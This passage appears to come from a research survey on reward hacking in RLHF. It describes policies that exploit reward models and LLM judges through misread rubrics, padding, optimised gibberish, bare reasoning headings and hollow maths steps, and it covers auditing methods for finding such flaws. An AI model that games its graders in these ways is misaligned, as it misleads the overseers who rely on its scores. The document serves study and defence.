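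The result is a problem for any experiment that uses a stronger model as its gold reward. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with gpt-oss-120b's score as the true reward, this training run would not count as hacking. But unlike the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study, these outputs would probably fool few human readers, because a person who asked for an essay would notice getting a refusal followed by applause instead.

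### Misread rubrics and incomplete ones

Rubrics should make a grader harder to fool, because it has to check specific criteria instead of forming an overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found two ways the grader can still reward the wrong answer. It can misread the rubric and credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. It can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

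The researchers, from Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one set of runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in another. To find misreadings, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

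With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains came from credit it hadn't earned. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to state a drug's dose and how often to take it, a grader might give credit for the dose alone, infer the frequency from a remark that never states it, or accept general advice about taking medicine. These three kinds of mistake were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seemed mostly to exploit the same mistakes more often, rather than find new ones.

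A better grader can reduce these errors, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the original model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

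The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain with reweighted rubrics, and language models rather than doctors judged the quality of the answers.

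*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a follow-up from September 2026, shows that how a rubric adds up its criteria also matters. If each criterion earns one point, an answer that fails to send the user to hospital can make up the lost point by mentioning hydration. Training Qwen3-4B on additive medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

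The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length was not the main cause. The full method also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

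The damage also depended on the subject. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, disagreed with each other in science, and strongly preferred the trained model in creative and other writing. An additive rubric may do less harm in writing because a good paragraph can make up for a weak one, whereas a medical answer that misses an emergency is still dangerous even if its advice about fluids is good.

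## Exploits that carry no readable meaning

Reward models usually give gibberish a low score, even though labelers' comparisons don't include it. But a search that optimizes only for score can find gibberish that scores far above a good answer.

Ordinary training is much less likely to find such text. When it goes badly wrong, it tends to produce something milder, such as garbled summaries or answers that stop after the first line.

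### Garbled summaries

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how hard they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies with PPO, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with ones people had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of labelers, so the summarisation experiment is useful evidence that human judgements follow the curve too.

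The paper includes samples from one heavily optimised policy, and they are all bad in much the same way. Most describe somebody who stubbornly refuses or delays something, then add three question marks and a remark about harm to progress or relationships. They end with a vulgar demand for change and a misspelt plea for help. The policy produces this pattern for posts about taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

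This policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, which is very large for text this short. The trained policy typically assigns its own summaries about $e^{250}$, or $10^{108}$, times the probability that the starting policy assigns them. Over a 50-token summary, that is a factor of about 150 per token. Best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{109}$ samples to reach the same divergence.

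The summaries are still readable. Stiennon and colleagues point out that they "reflect the rough gist of the post", and readers can usually learn who did what from the first few words. The rest resembles a caricature of a good summary, with a place for the problem, its consequences and the request for advice.

Some meaning may have survived in the text because the reward model responded to meaning. The team tested its later reward models on pairs of summaries, one of which swapped the people's roles. The smaller model scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one did so 97.2% of the time. If the earlier reward model was similar, a policy that completely ignored the post would have lost reward.

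### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

A policy normally starts out writing fluent text, which limits what it can discover about a reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* got around this limit by putting a fixed token mapping between the policy and the reward model. The mapping replaces each token in the policy's answer with another, much as a simple cipher replaces letters. The reward model receives only the result, which is gibberish even when the policy's own text is fluent.

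The policy then trains on the score alone, with no KL penalty and no access to the reward model's internals. Because the mapping never changes, the policy can gradually learn which of its token sequences map to high-scoring gibberish. The researchers tried two mappings. One treats the policy's tokens as if they came from a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary once before training.

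Their main target was an eight-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also attacked a version based on Qwen. After training on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, each policy wrote eight answers to each of 100 new prompts. The researchers then compared the scores of these answers with those of GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

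| Text scored | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Some of these score gaps are implausibly large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 26.3 points implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. Even the 6.7-point lead for the shuffled vocabulary and the Qwen-based model implies odds of about 800 to one.

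The high averages reflect consistently high scores. With the shuffled vocabulary and the Llama-based model, the worst of the eight answers to a prompt scored +42.78 on average and the best +44.54. The same mapping worked slightly less well on the Qwen-based model, where 57 of the 800 answers failed to outscore GPT-5's. Six prompts accounted for 48 of those failures, because all eight answers to each one failed. GPT-5's answers to those prompts may have scored unusually high.

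One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. After the mapping, the policy's output consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

### What the baselines and the length test show

The high scores depend on particular patterns that the policy found during training. They can't be explained by the reward model favoring anything unfamiliar, because random tokens are unfamiliar too and they scored badly. The mapping alone doesn't explain them either. Before training, answers that had gone through the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5.

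Random tokens seldom repeat, while the successful outputs repeat the same fragments many times, so the baselines don't show whether the high scores come from repetition, the specific tokens or both. A further baseline of random fragments, repeated in the same way, would help to separate the two effects.

The researchers tested the effect of length, using the Llama-based model and the first mapping. They truncated the policy's outputs at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions had negative scores, and every version up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average of +17.48. The score then jumped from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to more than +30 at 2,048.

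The paper concludes that the extreme reward appears only when the text is long enough, but the reward may depend on the text's ending instead. Training rewarded complete outputs of up to 2,048 tokens, never shorter pieces of them, and reward models of this kind usually compute their score at the end of the text. Cutting off the last 256 tokens both shortens the text and removes its ending. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would help to tell these explanations apart. In either case, a lower length limit might not be much of a defence, since a policy could be trained under that limit from the start.

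These scores are much higher than any Kwa and colleagues found when they searched a different reward model, though they acknowledged that a better search might reveal heavy-tailed errors. High scores alone don't show that the errors are heavy-tailed, because that also depends on how rare such text is under the starting policy.

### Why an ordinary policy would probably miss it

In ordinary training, no mapping sits between the policy and the reward model, so the policy can earn the reward for gibberish only by writing the gibberish itself. A fluent language model almost never does this.

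If the starting policy gives each token in a particular 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand, the whole piece has a probability of about $10^{-6144}$. The policy will never write it by chance, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes. The policy might still reach the gibberish in small steps if slightly garbled answers scored slightly higher than fluent ones. The length test gives some reason to doubt this, because even long stretches of the gibberish scored below GPT-5's answers.

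A KL penalty further reduces the incentive to write the gibberish. A policy that always wrote this piece would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 from the starting policy. Even with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, that subtracts about 140 points, while the gibberish scores about 26 points more than a good answer. Repetition would lower the penalty, because repeated text soon becomes easy for a language model to predict. But the penalty would have to fall by more than 80% before the gain outweighed it.

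The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a top-ranked reward model can badly misjudge gibberish, but weak evidence that RLHF would exploit the error, because ordinary training probably almost never exposes it. The error could matter more when the text doesn't come from a policy in training. For example, developers also use reward models to select training data, and an outsider could get text selected without making it fluent.

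The paper recommends retraining reward models on the gibberish as a defence, but leaves this to future work.

### Training a policy to find bad answers

An earlier search used no mapping. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second scores as low as possible. The target's score for each answer also has to beat its average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The second reward model stands in for a person who would notice that the answer is bad.

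This assumes that the two reward models make different mistakes and that disagreement between them is a sign of low quality. The researchers, from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, tested the second assumption using two reward models trained on the same data in a different order, with a third as the gold reward. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). Among the answers the search produced, disagreement was much larger and the correlation was −0.70. So a large disagreement is a useful warning, but penalising small ones during training would mostly add noise.

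They then attacked three reward models that were among the best at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the policy's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they also trained policies against each reward model in the usual way, but for three times the length that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Search, judged by people | Search, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Search, judged by Llama 405B | Long ordinary training, judged by people |
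|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from four annotators who judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method produced each answer. They judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, while Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that LLM judges underestimate the success rate because the same answers can fool them too.

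Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, and the largest Nemotron model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. These answers are odd but readable. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with nonsense in the middle. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* classes all of these attacks as readable, which fits the attacks on the first two models better than those on the third.

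An ordinary language model can therefore learn to write at least some gibberish when its reward favours bad answers. Long training on the target's score alone rarely produced gibberish. In a companion experiment with smaller reward models, the overtrained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The gibberish seems to come mostly from adding the second reward model, because it rewards the policy for writing badly.

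### Retraining on what the search finds

Bukharin and colleagues used the bad answers to repair reward models. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average and marked the ordinary answer as better, so no person had to label anything. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched it for weaknesses again. After two rounds, the search stopped finding weaknesses.

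Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best policy was only a little better than before, so the main benefit was more stable training.

Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the method's results worse, perhaps because the bad answers are too similar to one another. The search also misses any flaw that both reward models share, and the procedure takes about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. When the search fails after two rounds, a different search might still find a weakness. The researchers did not test the repaired models with a token mapping, which another team introduced a year later.

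### When a search fails

Searches for high-scoring token sequences don't always work. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. They took incorrect solutions to eight competition maths problems and searched for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the score, using the reward model's gradients to indicate which changes to the text would raise the score most. They then added the same tokens to incorrect solutions to eight new problems.

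The smallest reward model, Skywork's with 1.5 billion parameters, was easy to exploit. On the new problems, adding 100 tokens raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924, where 1 is the maximum. The tokens were mostly logical connectives and formatting, which are common in correct solutions but contain no information about the problem. The average score from a seven-billion-parameter version rose only slightly, from 0.320 to 0.377, and the score from a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

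Tiwari and colleagues think the Qwen model resists because it takes the lowest score among the steps, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low. This is plausible, but the search also lowered the Qwen model's score on the problems it was optimising for, from 0.658 with no added tokens to 0.437. Because the search failed to improve on its starting point, it doesn't show that no tokens could raise the score. Sixteen problems are also a small sample for ranking reward models by robustness.

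When the researchers trained a policy against the same Qwen model with GRPO, the reward rose to its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, which introduced a step-by-step solution but didn't give one. This reward model checks for the first wrong step, and an answer that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step. A developer who relied on the gradient search would have judged this reward model the safest of the three.

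When trained against the small Skywork model, the policy instead wrote elaborate but incorrect maths that scored above 0.8, while its accuracy never rose above about 4%. When the researchers rephrased its answers without changing the maths, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The gradient search had shown that a string of connectives could score over 0.9 on this reward model, but the policy found an exploit that looked like a solution.

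### Answers with almost nothing in them

LLM judges can reward near-empty answers too, even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the smaller model's answer and a reference answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched, which should be much easier than judging quality in general.

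During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its answers were the same two-word heading that normally introduces reasoning, with nothing after it. Nearly all the others were a single sentence saying that a solution would follow. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

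The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but such a penalty does little against this exploit. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in ten with the heading and stops there in one of every thousand of those. It then writes the bare heading once in 10,000 answers, so a full run, with four answers to each of 30,000 questions, would contain about 12 bare headings by chance. Always giving this answer would mean a KL divergence of about 9, which subtracts only 0.09 points from the reward when a correct answer earns 1. The same penalty would have subtracted about 140 points for the long gibberish.

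Zhao and colleagues then tested how widespread the weakness was. They wrote ten near-empty answers, each just a space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening in one of several languages, and gave them to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The commercial models accepted them less often, with GPT-4o averaging 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. But a model in training can settle on whichever answer is accepted most often, so the worst cases matter more than the averages. GPT-4o's highest rate for a single answer on a single set of questions was 53.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 57.7%. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges.

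Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions did best overall, and error rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare its own solution with the reference instead of the policy's. If so, an empty answer would pass whenever the judge can solve the problem.

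One test of this explanation removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school-level maths problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of harder ones, which fits the explanation well. Removing the question helped less on open-ended questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. For these, a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

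Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five judgements lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the seven-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 answers written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples of judging. The retrained judge accepted the near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human judgements about as well as a similar judge trained without the extra examples.

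Most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. The judge trained without the truncated answers had an average error rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% before any fine-tuning. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the worst-case error rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test answers was in the training data, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned phrases. However, the researchers did not report training a new policy against it.

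### Text that never stops

A policy's output can also lose meaning by becoming too long. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) describes a case in which the reward comes from a teacher, a second language model whose probabilities guide the training of a student. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's signal makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

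The researchers ranked the student's answers from before training by how strongly the teacher's signal favoured them. Some of the most favoured answers were extremely long and repeated themselves mechanically. The student rarely wrote such answers at first, but training amplified them until the student collapsed. This happened without any search for bad text, and the student didn't need to invent a new kind of answer.

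Because the bad answers came from the starting policy, the researchers could deal with them directly. When they excluded these answers from the training updates, the student recovered from the collapse. A student that started from a cleaner policy avoided the collapse.

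## Finding exploitable features in a reward model before training

Most of the exploits described so far were discovered only after a policy had learned them. Static auditing searches a reward model for exploitable errors before any policy trains against it. This takes little compute, and developers can fix the errors before training starts. But the damage an error does depends on its exposure, which is how often a policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the reward model rewards it. An audit without a policy can measure only the second factor.

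The methods differ mainly in how much the auditor has to guess beforehand. Benchmark designers have to think of every flaw they want to test for, whereas an auditor who scores every possible one-token answer only has to choose a question.

### Benchmarks of better and worse answers

A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts with answers of known quality. The score is the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the better answer first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Five groups of prompts test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". A sixth group has prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.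 A good reward model should score all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one of them.

The eight-billion-parameter model that ranked first averaged 84.1%, but it also scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. A model can do both because rare errors barely lower accuracy. The one-in-a-thousand quirk from the earlier example would appear about six times among the three wrong answers to each of 1,865 prompts, so it could lower accuracy by only about 0.3 points, yet best-of-1,000 sampling would still usually select an answer with the quirk.

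*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for known biases more directly. It pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and includes three versions of each: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" set mentioned earlier consists of the three in which the wrong answer is more detailed or more formatted than the correct one. On that set, a leading reward model of the time picked the correct answer in only 46.6% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark shows whether a reward model favors style or correctness when the two conflict, but it covers only length and Markdown.

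A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well it selects among finished answers much better than how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score (0.87). They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy, mostly when they and the policy came from different base models. The score probably predicts best-of-16 results better because that method only selects among ordinary answers, which are much like those in the benchmark.

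Even the PPO experiment provides little evidence about overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. This shows a policy's peak performance but not how far its performance fell afterwards.

Other studies agree that accuracy is a weak guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results in RLHF. The RM-Bench paper reports a strong correlation with PPO results, but Malik and colleagues found low correlations for both their own benchmark and others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accuracy can be a poor guide because accuracy on one distribution of answers does not guarantee accuracy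 on another, and training changes the distribution.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do far more harm than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out how much each answer influences training. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the number $z(y)$ that sets an answer's probability changes at the rate

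$$\frac{d}{dt} z(y) = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the policy's average reward. An answer with a probability of 0.2 that scores 0.1 above average gets a push of 0.02. An answer with a probability of one in a million that scores a full point above average gets a push of 0.000001.

Errors on improbable answers therefore hardly affect a training run of a given length. This guarantee weakens quickly in longer runs, because the threshold below which an answer's starting probability is negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, a policy can get stuck on it. A reward model that scores the mediocre answer too low prevents this.

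Their proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. But the versions of accuracy they derived, which weight errors by how much harm they are likely to do, usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak. The weights depend on the starting policy, so this kind of audit has to consider that policy as well as the reward model.

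Benchmarks can reveal exploits that rely on surface features the designers deliberately varied or on errors in meaning they planted, such as false facts. They miss exploits that rely on features nobody thought to vary. They also miss non-semantic exploits, because the answers in these benchmarks are ordinary text.

### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who suspects a particular feature is exploitable can test it with a counterfactual edit, which changes only that feature in an answer, and then score the edited answer. The difference between the original and edited scores is the reward for the feature.

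In an example from RM-Bench, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

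An edit meant to change one feature often changes others too. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model favours answers that address the question directly before giving context. One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The original answer was muddled, mentioning that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but also that they can't fly naturally. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the edit also made the answer clear and correct, so the 2.7-point gain can't all be attributed to directness.

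In the other direction, the editing model took a good answer to the same question, which began by stating that cattle can't fly, and moved that statement to the end. The score fell from 7.062 to 5.750. This looks like a better test because the answer remains correct, but the editing model also deleted a closing offer to answer further questions, which may account for some of the 1.3-point drop.

He and colleagues told the editing model to preserve everything unrelated to the feature, including mistakes. Two LLM judges scored the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for this, yet the cattle edits come from the same evaluation. Another safeguard, which He and colleagues cite from earlier work by Reber and colleagues, is to use a second round of rewriting to correct for the editor's accidental changes.

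In another example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. One answer works through several steps to reach 24 and scores 4.812. The other gives only 4, with a stated confidence of 95%, and scores 2.391. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.586. Those steps were wrong and led to a wrong answer, so removing them could hardly have made the answer worse, and the reward model was rewarding the appearance of reasoning.

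Counterfactual edits can reveal both surface-form and meaning-level exploits, as long as the auditor thinks of the feature and can change it without changing the answer's quality. They are much less suited to finding non-semantic exploits, because small edits to a readable answer normally produce another readable answer.

### Having a language model suggest the features

RewardExplainer, published in September 2026, uses a language model to suggest which features to test. The language model receives a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored. It proposes short descriptions of features that may explain the higher score, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers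 the score.

These results also serve as training data. He and colleagues trained small open models as explainers, first to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o and then, using DPO, to favor passing descriptions over failing ones. With the reward model FsfairX as the target, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Some of the explainer's descriptions probably passed by luck, since any change in the right direction counts, however small.

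Good reward models should favour clear steps and direct answers, so a feature that raises the score isn't necessarily a flaw. To isolate the flaws, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and kept a feature description only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining descriptions.

For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected exploits: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. Precise statements of uncertainty can be a meaning-level exploit. In the paper's example, an answer predicts about 70% accuracy with 80–90% confidence, a figure with no basis in the prompt. If people also fall for invented precision, they will agree with the reward model, and the filter will wrongly discard the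 description.

The researchers then used these descriptions to repair the reward models. They had GPT-4o insert a suspected exploit into answers that people had already rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. For each reward model, between 528 and 811 of these pairs passed checking, and the researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary comparisons. They trained a control version on the same total amount of data, using only ordinary comparisons. The table gives accuracy on two tests of vulnerability to misleading features.

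| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

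On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs produced most of the gains for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, while Skywork, the strongest model at the start, gained little from either kind of data. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. The targeted pairs therefore seem useful for weaker reward models, but these are all benchmark scores, and He and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired models.

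RewardExplainer can find exploits in an answer's surface form or meaning that nobody listed in advance. But its suggestions come from differences between two ordinary answers, so it can only describe a feature that appears in one of them. It is therefore unlikely to find exploits that consist of long gibberish no language model has written.

### Searching the data for shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) searches a dataset for shortcuts. It uses a language model to read batches of examples without their labels and suggest surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than five list items. UNMASK then runs every pattern on the whole dataset and tests whether it predicts the label. A pattern has to pass this test on two separate parts of the data, which removes many coincidences.

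The strength of a pattern is its odds ratio. For example, in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it doesn't.

A model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. For ordinary text classifiers, UNMASK therefore has a further stage that edits a pattern out and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Of ten patterns it found in MNLI, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern that neither relied on had an odds ratio of 10, much higher than the one for "never".

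Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, but without this stage, so they tested the data and not a reward model. Among prompts about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factual prompts, and a teacherly opening predicted it in the maths prompts. Length was predictive even where several answers were correct, with an odds ratio of 2. None of the 95 candidate patterns held up in the prompts with precise instructions.

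The most extreme result came from the safety prompts, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label every time. This may not be a shortcut, because many of these prompts ask for something harmful and refusing is often the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because praise is what the task measures.

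The results are still a useful warning about benchmarks, because if length and formatting help separate right answers from wrong ones, a reward model can get part of its score without judging the content. The results don't show that any reward model does this. RewardBench 2 is a test set, so they also don't show what reward models learn from their training data.

UNMASK can find only surface-form exploits because every pattern has to be a simple piece of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't detect shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style. It would also miss non-semantic exploits, since a pattern can match gibberish only if the dataset contains it.

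### Scoring every possible token

Testing one-token answers removes almost all the guessing, because there are few enough to score every one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, including words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking without a search that might miss some tokens.

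Two small reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect this is because these words appear mainly in unsafe answers that labelers rejected, but they couldn't check.

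The researchers compared the reward models with people who visited a website and chose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. On average, a reward model and the visitors ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, and two reward models did so for about 78%. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten reward models, but one put "Sports bra" first. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the visitors and around 6,600th for the reward models, out of more than 7,000 topics. The comparison is rough because the visitors weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question.

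Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. This effect was clear in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. A policy could exploit it by choosing more common words.

Testing one token at a time can reveal rewards for particular words, which may be surface-form or meaning-level exploits. It can't reveal rewards for padding, flattery or invented justifications, because a single token can't contain them. It also shows how a reward model scores individual meaningless tokens, but can miss a vulnerability to long strings of gibberish. The fragments of code scored near the bottom for one model, whereas the gibberish that beat GPT-5 scored highly only at around 2,000 tokens.

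Scoring every answer of more than one token isn't practical, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion answers of two tokens and two quadrillion of three. Christian and colleagues instead used the reward model's gradients to guide a search for high-scoring answers, and many of the results were ungrammatical and full of emoji. Such a search can find non-semantic exploits, but it can't show that none exist because it doesn't check every answer.

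### Values inherited from the base model

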